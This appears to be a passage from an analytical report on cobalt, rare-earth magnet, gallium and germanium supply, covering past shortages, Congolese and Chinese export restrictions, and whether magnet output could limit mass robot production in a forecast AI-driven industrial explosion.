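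Simon was also lucky with the timing of the bet. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) examined the prices of the same five metals from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 possible ten-year bets. This is weaker evidence for Ehrlich than it looks, because the periods overlap and only ten of them could be fully separate. Wages have also risen much faster than metal prices, so a blue-collar worker in 2018 had to work about 89% less time than one in 1900 to buy the same basket of metals.

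Prices of these metals rose in many decades, but each time the mines later produced more. The bet and the later calculations suggest that the world was not close to exhausting the metals. Neither provides much evidence about denial, because the bet compared prices on two days ten years apart, and a supply cut that began and ended between those days would not have shown up in the result.

Such a comparison can miss large swings in price, as it would have for cobalt, which was not in the basket. Cobalt cost $6.85 a pound in mid-1978 and as little as $3.60 in September 1985, according to The Northern Miner's *Cobalt shows political clout*. The price nearly quadrupled between those dates, but someone betting on only those two prices would have seen a fall of almost half.

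### The fighting in Shaba in 1978

Congo, then called Zaire, produced 47% of the world's cobalt in 1977, nearly all of it from around the town of Kolwezi in Shaba province, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1978). In May 1978, a group opposed to Zaire's president, Mobutu Sese Seko, attacked the province from Angola. The Northern Miner's *Changes in the cobalt market* explains that Zaire and Zambia supplied almost all cobalt at the time and sold it at a price set by the producers. The producers raised this price in five steps from $6.85 to $25 a pound. Buyers without a contract paid about $15 more than that on the open market.

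The loss of output was small. The mines stopped for only weeks, and Zaire still produced more cobalt in 1978 than in 1977. Even if Kolwezi had lost a month's output, the year's world supply would have fallen by only about 4%. With the price elasticity that Ryter and colleagues use for cobalt today, that loss would raise the price by about 9%. Most of the actual price increase must have had other causes, above all stockpiling by buyers who feared another attack.

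The cobalt shortage was mostly fear, but it still changed which materials manufacturers used. Loudspeaker makers switched from alnico, an alloy of aluminium, nickel and cobalt, to ferrite magnets, which are weaker for their size but contain no cobalt. Samarium-cobalt magnets, then common in speakers, phones and electric motors, also became less attractive. According to InTeGrate's *Unit 2 Reading*, a set of university teaching materials, researchers' search for alternatives led to the neodymium magnet.

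Jet engine makers found cobalt harder to replace. The hottest parts of their engines are made of superalloys, metals that stay strong at very high temperatures, and any new alloy needs long and expensive certification. They replaced some cobalt with nickel, but later put cobalt back into certain alloys because the parts performed better with it.

*The cobalt market revisited* concludes that four decades of such adjustments had not changed the market much by 2018. Cobalt was still mostly a by-product, the cheapest supplies were still in Congo, and substitutes still performed worse. It predicts more short price spikes, each with a supply "crisis".

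### The shortage that analysts expected for electric cars

By 2018 the worry was about batteries. In a lithium-ion battery, lithium ions move back and forth between two electrodes. In most electric cars sold in Europe and America, the positive electrode, or cathode, contained nickel, manganese and cobalt (NMC).

In *Cobalt*, a report published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Alves Dias, Blagoeva and colleagues (2018) expected 130 million electric cars on the world's roads by 2030, up from 3.2 million in 2017. Demand for cobalt could triple within a decade. The Centre concluded that demand would exceed supply in 2020, and more consistently from 2025. Replacing cobalt with other metals could reduce the amount needed for electric cars in 2030 by 29%. In *Electric Car Revolution Could Stall on Cobalt Shortage*, Gardner (2018) inferred from the expected shortage that the move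 to electric cars might be delayed.

Banks and market analysts made similar forecasts. Engineering News' *Electric vehicles seen driving cobalt crunch by mid-2020s* reported the Swiss bank UBS's forecasts for 2025. The outcomes in the last column come from *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026), a yearly survey by the Cobalt Institute, the industry's trade association.

| | UBS forecast for 2025 | Outcome in 2025 |
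|---|---|---|
| Electric share of new cars | 16% | 23% |
| Cobalt demand | at least 190,000 tons | 276,000 tons |
| Cobalt market | deficit in the mid-2020s | surplus of 19,000 tons, counting all the cobalt that Congo mined |

UBS therefore underestimated both electric cars and cobalt demand, but the mines still produced enough. The Joint Research Centre was right about 2020, when demand exceeded supply by 14,000 tons, and the deficit grew to 27,000 tons in 2021. But supply exceeded demand every year from 2022 to 2025.

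Much of the surplus came from Kisanfu, a mine that the Chinese company CMOC opened in Congo in 2023. It produced over 80,000 tons of cobalt in 2025, almost twice as much as all of Indonesia, the second-largest producer. A typical Congolese mine yields one ton of cobalt for every ten tons of copper, but Kisanfu yields one for every 2.6. *Stabilizing Cobalt Markets*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes how the extra cobalt hurt competitors such as Jervois, which opened the only cobalt mine in the United States in 2022 and closed it the following year, when prices collapsed.

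### Batteries without cobalt

Carmakers also found ways to use less cobalt. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries contain no cobalt or nickel. Chemists had known the cathode material since the 1990s, and Chinese companies were already making LFP batteries in 2018. According to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026*, LFP's share of the batteries in new electric vehicles was over 55% in 2025, up from nearly 50% in 2024. Makers of nickel manganese cobalt (NMC) batteries also switched to recipes with more nickel. In the most common recipes, cobalt is now only about a tenth of the metal in the cathode, not counting lithium.

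By a rough calculation, LFP was already replacing about half of the cobalt that electric vehicles would otherwise have needed in 2025, compared with the 29% that the Joint Research Centre thought possible by 2030. According to the Cobalt Institute, 48% of the electric-vehicle batteries produced in 2025 contained cobalt, and they used 113,000 tons of it. If the other 52% had needed as much per kilowatt-hour, factories would have used about 120,000 tons more, and the surplus would have become a deficit of around 100,000 tons. The actual deficit would have been smaller, because a higher price would have increased supply and deterred some buyers.

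Fear of a shortage was only one reason for the switch to LFP batteries. They cost over 40% less per kilowatt-hour than NMC batteries in 2025, although part of that gap reflects the simpler batteries that power grids use for storage. LFP was gaining market share in early 2025 even though cobalt prices were at record lows. A forecaster in 2018 could have seen that LFP batteries existed, but would have had to guess how cheap they would become.

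### Congo's ban and quotas

The surplus led to the next shortage. By mid-February 2025 cobalt hydroxide, the half-refined powder that Congo exports, sold for only $5.60 a pound, about what it cost to produce. Congo taxes cobalt exports according to the market price, so its revenue had fallen too. On 22 February the government banned all cobalt exports to raise the price. It extended the ban in June and replaced it with quotas on 16 October.

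The Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report Q4 2025* (2026) reports that 21 miners have a quota. For 2026, they and the Congolese state may export 96,600 tons, about half of what Congo mined in 2025, plus an unused allowance from the previous year. At first they could export almost nothing because officials had not yet set up the tests and paperwork the new rules required.

| Date | Restriction | Cobalt hydroxide, per pound |
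|---|---|---|
| Mid-February 2025 | none | $5.60 |
| March 2025 | ban | $11.50 |
| End of September 2025 | ban, with quotas announced | $15.25 |
| End of 2025 | quotas, but no shipments yet | $25.25 |
| 24 June 2026 | quotas, with shipments under way | $25.40 |

Mines still had ore during the shortage. Congolese mines earn most of their money from copper, so they kept working during the export ban and stored the cobalt. They mined nearly 200,000 tons of cobalt in 2025, but only about 41,000 had left the country before the ban. Outside Congo, supply fell short of demand by 96,000 tons, and refiners covered the gap from stocks. Indonesia increased its output by 29% to 42,500 tons and became the largest supplier available to buyers. But its cobalt plants depend on sulphur, three-quarters of which came from the Middle East. When the Strait of Hormuz closed, the Cobalt Institute's *Biannual Cobalt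 Market report H1 2026* (2026) cut its forecast for the main Indonesian cobalt product by 9%.

The price of cobalt hydroxide peaked in April 2026 and had almost halved by November, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026). It fell even though Congo exported only 61,441 tons in the first nine months of the year, compared with over 145,000 in the same period of 2024.

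Recycling was a large part of the reason. Shanghai Metals Market's *Expectations vs Fundamentals* (2026) estimates that recycled material rose from about 13% of the raw material for Chinese cobalt products in early 2025 to about 34% in the second quarter of 2026. China's recycling plants already had far more capacity than scrap to process, and in August 2025 China began to allow imports of high-grade "black mass", the powder left after old batteries are shredded. The plants could therefore raise their output quickly once cobalt became expensive.

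Demand was also weaker than the industry had hoped. The Cobalt Institute's mid-year report still predicted that demand would grow by 8% in 2026, while Shanghai Metals Market reported that battery makers were buying only what they needed immediately. Prices later fell, which fits Shanghai Metals Market's account better. S&P Global reported that LFP already had 80.9% of China's battery market in February, and quoted an NMC cathode maker as saying it was buying no cobalt sulphate.

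At the end of June, Congo's regulator also took back the export rights that miners had not used, as Reuters' *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026) reported. Miners hurried to ship before the deadline. Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026) found that June accounted for almost half of the second quarter's exports, and this cobalt reached China over the following months, when buyers already had more bargaining power than sellers.

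On 30 November 2026 Congo banned cobalt exports again. The ban covers every mine, whether industrial or dug by hand. According to ABC News' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for batteries* (2026), the regulator cited weak consumption and growing stocks. The regulator will review the ban after four months.

The fall in the cobalt price may explain why the government acted. Congo was exporting about 42% as much cobalt as in 2024, but in June it earned over four times as much per pound as at the start of 2025, so its revenue rose. After the price almost halved, the smaller exports were worth only about as much as unrestricted exports had been at the early 2025 price. Another ban may raise the price again, but it also gives battery makers another reason to avoid cobalt. The Cobalt Institute had already warned that the quotas could permanently destroy some demand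 in 2027.

### What it cost to avoid cobalt

The restrictions hardly slowed electric cars. Sales rose by 22% in 2025 and the average battery became 8% cheaper, even though the price of refined cobalt metal rose from $10.75 to $24.75 a pound. A 60 kWh battery that uses cobalt contains roughly 10 kg of it, so the increase added about $300 to the cost of a car with that kind of battery, and nothing to the cost of a car with an LFP battery, which contains no cobalt. In 2018, lowering a forecast of electric-car sales because of cobalt would have made the forecast less accurate.

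This suggests that a shortage of one material need not stop a technology if another design is already on sale and customers can accept its drawbacks. LFP's main drawback is weight. The latest LFP cells store up to 205 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with 265 for NMC, which is about 29% more. Many car buyers accept a shorter range for a lower price. Jet engine makers can't trade performance for price in the same way, and superalloys still used 20,000 tons of cobalt in 2025. Only a few refineries make cobalt metal pure enough for these alloys. Some of the alloys go into gas turbines, for which AI data centres are a growing market.

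The other drawback is dependence on China. A European carmaker that switches to LFP is no longer affected by Congo's quotas but has to rely on Chinese suppliers. Chinese factories make almost all of the world's LFP cathode material, and most of the expertise is in China too. Carmakers outside China have been slower to switch. LFP had only a little over 10% of the European Union's market for electric-vehicle batteries in 2025, and nearly all of those batteries came from China, most of them already installed in cars.

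Manufacturers that stay with NMC also depend on China, which refines 79% of the world's cobalt and makes most NMC precursors, the chemicals used to make the cathodes. The IEA's *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026) estimates that over 70% of the electric vehicles built outside China rely on Chinese batteries or components. In October 2025 China announced export controls on LFP components, cathode materials and the machinery for making them, then paused the controls for a year. Korean companies are investing in LFP plants, and a production base is under construction in Indonesia, but battery factories in Europe and the United States still have costs up to 50% higher than Chinese factories.

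## Rare-earth magnets and forecasts of mass robot production

Humanoid robots need rare-earth magnets in their joints, the same magnets that electric car motors usually contain. Carmakers could avoid cobalt by buying batteries without it, but the motors are harder to change. China makes nearly all rare-earth magnets and restricted the supply twice in 2025. Any forecast in which robots build more robots therefore depends on that supply.

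### Why motors need these magnets

An electric motor turns because two magnetic fields push and pull on each other. Coils of wire produce one of the fields. In many motors, electric currents also produce the other, which wastes energy as heat. A permanent magnet supplies that field without any current. The IEA's *Rare Earth Elements* (April 2026) puts the energy saving from rare-earth magnets at about 20–40%.

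The usual magnet is an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron, often with some praseodymium, a very similar metal. It stores about ten times as much magnetic energy for its size as ferrite, the cheap magnet that loudspeaker makers adopted after the cobalt shortage of 1978. When hot, it loses its magnetisation more easily under the opposing field from the coils. Two heavier and scarcer rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, help to prevent this, and magnets containing them can withstand up to 230°C. Heavy rare earths make up about 8.5–11% of the weight of the magnets in high-performance car motors.

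The motor that drives an electric car contains 2–4 kg of magnets. A humanoid robot weighs far less than a car but needs about 30 motors, according to *China’s Dominance in Robotics Industry Raises Supply Chain Concerns* (China Money Network, 2026). Tesla's robot, Optimus, reportedly contains up to 3.5 kg of magnets (Nandi, *Material Demand Shapes Robot and Drone Manufacturing*, 2026).

China's share rises at each step towards the finished magnet. In 2024 it mined 60% of the magnet rare earths, refined 91% and made 94% of sintered magnets, the strong kind that factories press from powder and bake. Japan made about 5%, so the concentration index for these magnets is about 8,900, not far below gallium's. In 2005 China and Japan each made about half of these magnets. Refining has become slightly less concentrated since 2024. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*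 (2026) puts the top refiner's share at 85% in 2025 and forecasts a fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time.

The supply of dysprosium and terbium is also vulnerable because over 40% of it is mined in Myanmar, mostly at informal mines in Kachin State that sell their ore across the border to Chinese refineries. Local conflicts over who governs the area closed the border at the end of 2024, and it reopened only gradually.

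### The 2010 dispute with Japan

In September 2010 Japan's coastguard arrested a Chinese fishing captain near islands that both countries claim. China then cut off rare-earth exports to Japan for about two months, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group. Chinese officials denied ordering an embargo. China was also limiting exports to all countries through quotas and licences, and some rare-earth prices rose as much as tenfold. The World Trade Organization later ruled against these limits, and China removed them.

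Japan's government responded by funding programmes to redesign the motors in cars, industrial machines and hard disks. It also helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company that now runs the largest rare-earth refinery outside China. By the figures usually quoted, China supplied about 90% of Japan's rare-earth imports in 2010 and about 60% a decade later. Japan's total demand is still nearly 30% below its 2010 level, which the IEA credits largely to the redesign programmes. These figures imply that Japan roughly halved its purchases from China. But some of the fall may have come from manufacturing moving abroad, since Japan's share of world magnet production shrank over the same period.

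### The controls of 2025 and 2026

On 4 April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Neodymium isn't on the list, but a neodymium magnet with added dysprosium or terbium needs a licence. Magnet makers started to replace these two metals with others, including holmium.

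On 9 October China added holmium and four more elements to the list. It also announced controls on equipment for processing rare earths, and on parts and products that contain them. The IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) explains that from 1 December the rules would have covered goods made outside China. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence if certain Chinese materials made up more than 0.1% of a product's value, or if the company had used Chinese rare-earth technology. The United States has long used this method to limit China's access to advanced chips.

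The rule on foreign-made goods never took effect. After Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026, one day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027 while the two governments negotiated a trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) reported that the extension covers six notices from 2025. It repeals none of them.

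| Announced | What needs a Chinese licence | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and magnets containing them | In force |
| October 2025 | Holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 | Equipment and technology for processing rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
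| October 2025 | Foreign-made goods with Chinese rare earths or technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| January 2026 | Goods for Japan with both civilian and military uses, under tighter rules | Outside the suspension |

Buyers of the strongest magnets still can't trade without restrictions. Exporters need a licence for each case under the April rules, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China didn't specify which goods its restrictions on Japan cover, but its list of goods with military uses includes rare earths.

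### Effects on car and robot makers

China's magnet exports fell sharply in April and May 2025, and some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere slowed their factories or closed them temporarily. Officials then granted licences and exports recovered. China exported 57,000 tons of magnets in 2025, almost as much as the 58,000 it exported in 2024, but a gap of a few weeks was enough to stop production because a factory can't finish a car with a motor missing. Even after trade resumed, Europeans paid up to six times as much as Chinese buyers for some rare earths.

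There is less evidence of the effect on robots. Baystreet.ca's *Robot Wars* reports that, within weeks, Elon Musk told investors that the licences had affected production of Optimus. The article promotes a rare-earth company, and it's unclear how many fewer robots Tesla made as a result. According to China Money Network, most humanoid robots shipped worldwide come from China. A refusal to license magnets could therefore slow American robot makers while their Chinese competitors kept growing, and a forecast of the number of robots worldwide might barely change.

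The IEA estimates that the October rules, if China enforced them in full, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that China refuses the licences and counts the full price of each car, phone or server that contains a magnet. The magnet rare earths sell for about $6.4 billion a year, a thousandth as much. Most manufacturers would pay several times the normal price for magnets before they stopped production, so higher prices would direct the remaining supply to the most valuable products.

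AI data centres need few rare-earth magnets compared with mass robot production. China's magnet exports in 2025 would have been enough for about 6,700 AI data centres at 8.5 tons each, so a magnet shortage alone is unlikely to slow the growth of compute for long.

### The industrial explosion

Some forecasters expect robots to multiply very quickly once AI can do the intellectual work of running an economy. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that this would follow an intelligence explosion and proceed more slowly. They describe three stages:

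- **AI-directed human labour.** AI systems tell human workers what to do and how to do it better. Physical output could grow tenfold within a few years.
- **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. With today's physical technology, the whole system could make a copy of itself about once a year.
- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines assemble products from the molecular level up, and could multiply faster still.

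The argument depends on robots removing the shortage of labour. Today, a country that keeps building factories eventually runs out of people to work in them, and raising another worker takes about twenty years. If factories can also make robot workers, each round of output adds to both machines and labour. Output that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar doubling time from American data. Using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, Binder estimates that the economy would need about a year to produce a second set of its own machines and buildings if labour were free. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder defends this rate even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical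 world?* discusses the case for doubling every week and the limits that natural resources might impose.

Such rates have some precedent in wartime. In the Second World War, American carmakers switched to making tanks and aircraft within a few years. In a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up*, Kokotajlo recalled that combat aircraft production rose about tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. Kokotajlo guessed that robot production could grow tenfold a year if countries treated it as the key to winning a war. Epoch AI's more cautious *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that comparable shocks sped up production growth by a factor of 1.4–2.2, which would mean doubling times of 10–16 months for established types of robot.

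80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) uses weight to estimate how many robots the car industry could make. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each. If car factories could produce half that total weight in 80 kg robots, they would make about 840 million robots a year.

Ending car production would not free enough magnets for all the robots that converted car factories could assemble. According to the IEA, a conventional car contains about 0.9 kg of magnets and an electric car about 2.9 kg. If carmakers stopped making cars altogether, they would free at most about 120,000 tons of magnets a year, enough for 40 million robots at 3 kg each. That is about 5% of the number the factories could assemble.

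### How many magnets a billion robots need

A billion humanoid robots with 3 kg of magnet each would need 3 million tons. The IEA's projections imply that the world used about 90,000 tons of the four magnet rare earths (neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium) in 2024. A magnet is roughly 32% rare earth by weight, so this would make about 285,000 tons of magnets. The actual amount is lower because some of the metal goes into other products, but 300,000 tons a year is a fair round number. A billion robots would therefore take ten years of the world's entire output:

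3,000,000 tons ÷ 300,000 tons a year = 10 years

The robots would use just over three years of output at 1 kg each, and 15 years of output at 4.5 kg each, the highest figure that Baystreet.ca gives.

In practice, robot makers couldn't buy all the magnets, but output would also grow. Suppose that other industries keep the 300,000 tons they use now, that robot makers get everything above that, and that production grows at a rate g each year from 2026. After T years, robot makers will have received:

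300,000 × [(1 + g) + (1 + g)² + … + (1 + g)ᵀ − T] tons

The table shows the year in which this total would be enough for a billion robots.

| Growth in magnet output | 1 kg per robot | 3 kg per robot | 4.5 kg per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year, about what the IEA expects to 2030 | 2037 | 2043 | 2047 |
| 8% a year, about the rate since 2015 | 2034 | 2039 | 2042 |
| 25% a year | 2031 | 2033 | 2034 |
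| 100% a year | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |

At the growth rate the IEA expects, reducing the magnets from 3 kg to 1 kg would bring the date forward by six years. Raising growth from 5% to 25% would bring it forward by ten. The dates in the top rows are also optimistic, because the IEA expects electric cars and wind turbines to use most of the extra magnets.

The required growth in magnet output also depends on the target date. Building a billion robots by 2050, at 3 kg of magnets each, would require output to grow by only about 2.7% a year. The rate rises to about 15% for a 2035 target and about 57% for 2030. A forecast of a billion robots is therefore compatible with fairly ordinary growth in the magnet industry over 25 years, but not over five.

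Commercial forecasts are far lower. Bank of America expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). At 3 kg each, those 1.2 million would need 3,600 tons of magnets, about 1% of current output. The 6.5 million a year that Goldman Sachs forecasts by 2035 would need about 6.5%. The journal commentary that Nandi summarises covers 18 materials used in robots and drones. According to the commentary, the supply risks are largely manageable, but a million robots a year would add about 1,000 tons to demand for neodymium and praseodymium metal, about 20% of current American use. American companies would find it difficult to build even that many robots if they had to rely on domestic supply.

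Robot makers could probably outbid many other buyers for magnets. Bank of America expects the parts of a Chinese humanoid to cost less than $17,000 in 2030. If magnets cost $200 per kilogram, 3 kg per robot would add $600, which wouldn't make much difference to a company that expected the robot to replace a worker.

Magnet supply would become a serious problem at about 100 million robots a year, which would use all of today's magnet output. If production starts at 90,000 robots in 2026 and doubles every year, it would approach that level in 2036. With Kokotajlo's tenfold yearly growth, it would do so in 2029, and in 2030 robots would need nine times today's magnet output. A new rare-earth mine takes about eight years on average, so mines planned now would be ready in time for yearly doubling but not for tenfold growth.

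Binder's claim that a scarcity of raw materials isn't a hard barrier is plausible for the first few billion robots. The world's reserves contain more than 90 million tons of rare-earth oxides, and a billion robots would need the equivalent of about 1.1 million tons. If only a tenth of the reserves were the four magnet metals, there would still be enough for about eight billion robots. The 10 billion humanoids that Musk forecasts, according to Gasgoo's *Musk's Next Card*, would need more than that, and their magnets would take a century to produce at the current rate. The more immediate limits are how quickly companies can build mines, refineries and magnet factories, and whether China will sell to foreign robot makers in the meantime.

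### Motors without rare earths and magnets found by AI

Engineers can already build motors with ferrite magnets or with no permanent magnets at all. These motors tend to be bulkier or less efficient, which matters more in a robot's arm than in a washing machine because the shoulder has to lift the motors in the elbow and wrist. The easiest way to help robot makers may therefore be to replace rare-earth magnets in other products. Electric car motors use about 9% of the magnet rare earths. If carmakers switched entirely to motors without rare earths, they would free enough for about 8.5 million robots a year. That exceeds Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2035 but is only about 1% of what a billion robots a year would need.

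Another option is to keep the neodymium and remove the dysprosium and terbium. Manufacturers can use less of these two metals by cooling the motor better, or by concentrating them at the boundaries between the magnet's crystals, where they are most effective. Neodymium magnets with little or no heavy rare earth are now between pilot and commercial scale. A magnet with none of the seven elements doesn't fall under the April 2025 licensing rules, so switching to one could free a foreign robot maker from the controls now in force. But the neodymium would still probably come from a Chinese refinery, and China could add it to the list of controlled elements, as it did with holmium.

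Iron nitride, a compound of two abundant elements, could in theory make magnets about as strong as today's neodymium magnets. The American company Niron Magnetics has started building a factory for it in Minnesota. The IEA still places the technology between the laboratory and pilot production, with limited stability at high temperatures and unproven durability. AI might find a better material, but the IEA rates magnets designed by AI as even less mature. Based on modelling, these could cost about 20% as much as neodymium magnets, but nobody has shown that they can be made in bulk or will last.

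AI could also help with refining. Aclara Resources, a mining company, has opened a pilot plant in Virginia and is working with Argonne National Laboratory on AI models to improve how it separates rare earths. Since separation can require hundreds of stages, better control could make a small plant cheaper to run.

AI can speed up the search for a new magnet far more easily than it can speed up manufacturing. Going from discovery to mass production can take decades, as it did with LFP batteries. Proponents of an industrial explosion would expect AI to run the tests and design the factory much faster than people did, but building the factory would still take time. Epoch AI estimates 6–9 months for the fastest factories in China and over two years in most Western countries. If a good substitute emerged, magnets might delay a robot boom by only a few years, rather than the decade or more in the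 top rows of the table.

### New mines, new factories and state money

Companies outside China plan to mine more magnet rare earths than they can make into magnets. By 2035, their existing and announced projects could mine over 50,000 tons a year and refine just under 40,000, but could turn only 18,000 into magnets. Those 18,000 tons would go into 57,000 tons of magnets, enough for 19 million robots if no other industry bought any. The most difficult stages are turning refined oxide into metal and making the magnets, and some of the equipment takes several years to arrive. China's suspended October rules cover such equipment too, so enforcing them would slow construction of the plants meant to replace Chinese supply.

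Neodymium is mined together with much larger amounts of cerium and lanthanum, which sell for little. A mine that expands to supply magnet makers has to find buyers for these or bear the cost of extracting them. This makes new mines less profitable than one would expect from the price of neodymium.

The US government has taken on some of the risk by buying 15% of MP Materials, which owns the only American rare-earth mine, according to Industrial Info Resources. MP began making magnets in 2025. In February 2026 Trump announced a $12 billion plan to stockpile critical minerals. The IEA estimates that stockpiling enough magnet rare earths to cover a year of exposed imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of only about $200 million. A stockpile sized for current use would keep car factories running during a dispute, but it would do little for an industry that doubled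 its demand every year.

Investors in magnet plants have more reason to plan for a glut than for a billion robots. Industrial Info Resources' *Slow Market for U.S. Rare-Earth Magnets Sends Players Abroad* counts more than $5.8 billion of active and proposed magnet projects in the United States, but describes a domestic market so slow that companies are looking for business abroad. Gibson (2026), in *Rare earth magnet race risks global oversupply*, warns that too many countries are building magnet plants at once. These concerns are consistent with the calculation above, in which the robots in commercial forecasts would need only a few per cent of current output. An investor who built for an industrial explosion would probably go bankrupt if it came ten years late. The capacity for very fast growth is therefore unlikely to exist before the growth begins, unless a government pays for it.

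### Exports could shrink without a ban

China might also sell fewer magnets abroad because its own factories need them. Red Line, which studies how geopolitics affects AI, considers this a bigger threat to the United States than export controls. In its high-risk scenario, Chinese demand for rare earths grows by 10–12% a year, driven by electric cars and robots, while refining capacity outside China lags far behind. Exports then shrink because Chinese companies earn more by making finished products. In its low-risk scenario, Chinese demand grows by 5% or less, other countries expand at the same pace, and there is a temporary glut.

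If China makes about 280,000 tons of magnets a year and exports 57,000, its own factories use about 223,000. If their demand grew by 11% a year and production by 5%, a rough calculation suggests China would have nothing left to export after about four years. The result depends almost entirely on the gap between the two growth rates. If production grew by 9%, it would take about 12 years.

There is little sign of such a squeeze so far. Magnet exports were almost the same in 2025 as in 2024 despite the weeks of disruption, and for a decade the world's supply of rare earths grew faster than demand. The IEA also expects China's share of world demand to fall from nearly 60% to about 50% by 2050, and much of the material counted as Chinese demand is then exported in cars, appliances and robots. In a squeeze, foreign buyers could still get the robots, but foreign robot makers would struggle to compete,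 and a country that wanted its own robot industry would have to make its own magnets.

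## China's restrictions on gallium and germanium

China restricted exports of gallium and germanium almost two years before it restricted rare-earth magnets. The earlier restrictions were a more direct test of whether a government can slow AI by withholding a material, because data centres use gallium and germanium, while the magnets are needed for robots.

### Two by-products of larger industries

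Alumina refineries dissolve bauxite in hot caustic soda, which also dissolves a little gallium that the refiners capture with a resin. Germanium comes mainly from the residues of zinc smelters and the ash of certain coals. In *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, the US Geological Survey (USGS, 2024) put world production in 2022 at 638 tons of gallium and 210 tons of germanium. Germanium figures are unreliable. Fastmarkets, a price-reporting company, puts yearly demand at only 150–160 tons and China's share of supply at 60–70%, while other estimates of China's share exceed 90%.

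AI processors are made mainly of silicon, which emits light poorly. Gallium arsenide emits light better and is used in lasers that send data between servers, as well as in radio chips for phones. Gallium nitride is used in radar and in power converters, where it switches high voltages faster than silicon and loses less energy as heat.

The United States uses germanium mainly in optical fibre. Fibre makers add it to the glass core to raise the refractive index, which keeps the light inside. It also goes into infrared lenses and satellite solar cells. Advanced processors contain very thin layers of silicon mixed with germanium, so chip factories need some too, though far less than a gram per wafer.

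### Licences, a ban and a suspension

In August 2023 China began requiring export licences for eight gallium and six germanium products, according to Project Blue's *The impacts of suspending the ban on Ga–Ge–Sb exports to the USA* (2025). The rules didn't single out any country. But Wachtmeister found in *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025) that Chinese customs recorded no further sales of either metal to the United States or the Netherlands, which had both restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China.

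China made its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States official on 3 December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its own export controls again. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* explains that the order applied to people and organisations in any country, so a trader in Thailand who resold Chinese gallium to an American buyer would break Chinese law.

| Date | Chinese measure |
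|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for exports to all countries |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales to the United States, including through third countries |
| January 2025 | Controls on technology for extracting gallium |
| November 2025 | Ban suspended until 27 November 2026 |
| 24 November 2026 | Suspension extended to 27 January 2027 |

The suspension covers only one clause of the December 2024 order. The clause forbidding sales to American military users or for military purposes stayed in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Exporters also still need the licences introduced in 2023. The White House had announced that China would issue general licences that would effectively remove all controls imposed since 2023, but China's suspension order didn't mention the 2023 rules.

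American buyers therefore saw little benefit. In May 2026 Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole, in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, found no meaningful recovery in Chinese gallium exports. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, reported that it generally received permits to export to Asia and Europe but had received none for the United States. Chinese officials may have had a backlog of applications, worried about military uses, wanted to favour Chinese chipmakers, or wanted to keep leverage in trade talks. The longer the delay lasts, the less convincing a backlog becomes as the explanation.

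The latest extension of the suspension, for only two months, came a week after a summit between Xi and Trump. According to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026), it also followed new American export controls related to AI. A two-month suspension is little help to a company deciding whether to build a gallium plant, because the ban could return before the company has chosen a site.

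### Prices inside and outside China

European prices rose by 365% for gallium and 400% for germanium between July 2023, when China announced the export licences, and their peak in 2025. The Chinese gallium price rose much less and later fell. Export controls don't explain the whole increase for germanium, because much of it came in 2024, when Chinese prices were rising too. European and Chinese prices diverged more clearly in 2025.

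| Price outside China, per kg | Gallium | Germanium |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about $575 | $3,150 |
| July 2025 | $850–900 | $4,100–4,400 |
| October 2025 | – | $5,380 |
| April 2026 | $1,850 | – |

The July prices come from Argus' *European Ga, Ge prices surge on supply squeeze* (2025). By late May 2026, buyers in Europe were paying about $2,350 for the purest gallium, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Ex-China High-Purity Gallium Prices Continued to Rise Sharply* (2026). Chinese producers, by contrast, had too much gallium, and their stocks rose 65% in a single month, according to Asian Metal's *Monthly Gallium Market Report Apr 2026* (2026).

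High prices did little to revive germanium production in the United States. A Tennessee zinc mine whose ore contains germanium stopped work in November 2023. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) reports that the mine stayed shut even though the average European price of germanium nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. Such a mine earns most of its revenue from zinc.

### Trade through third countries

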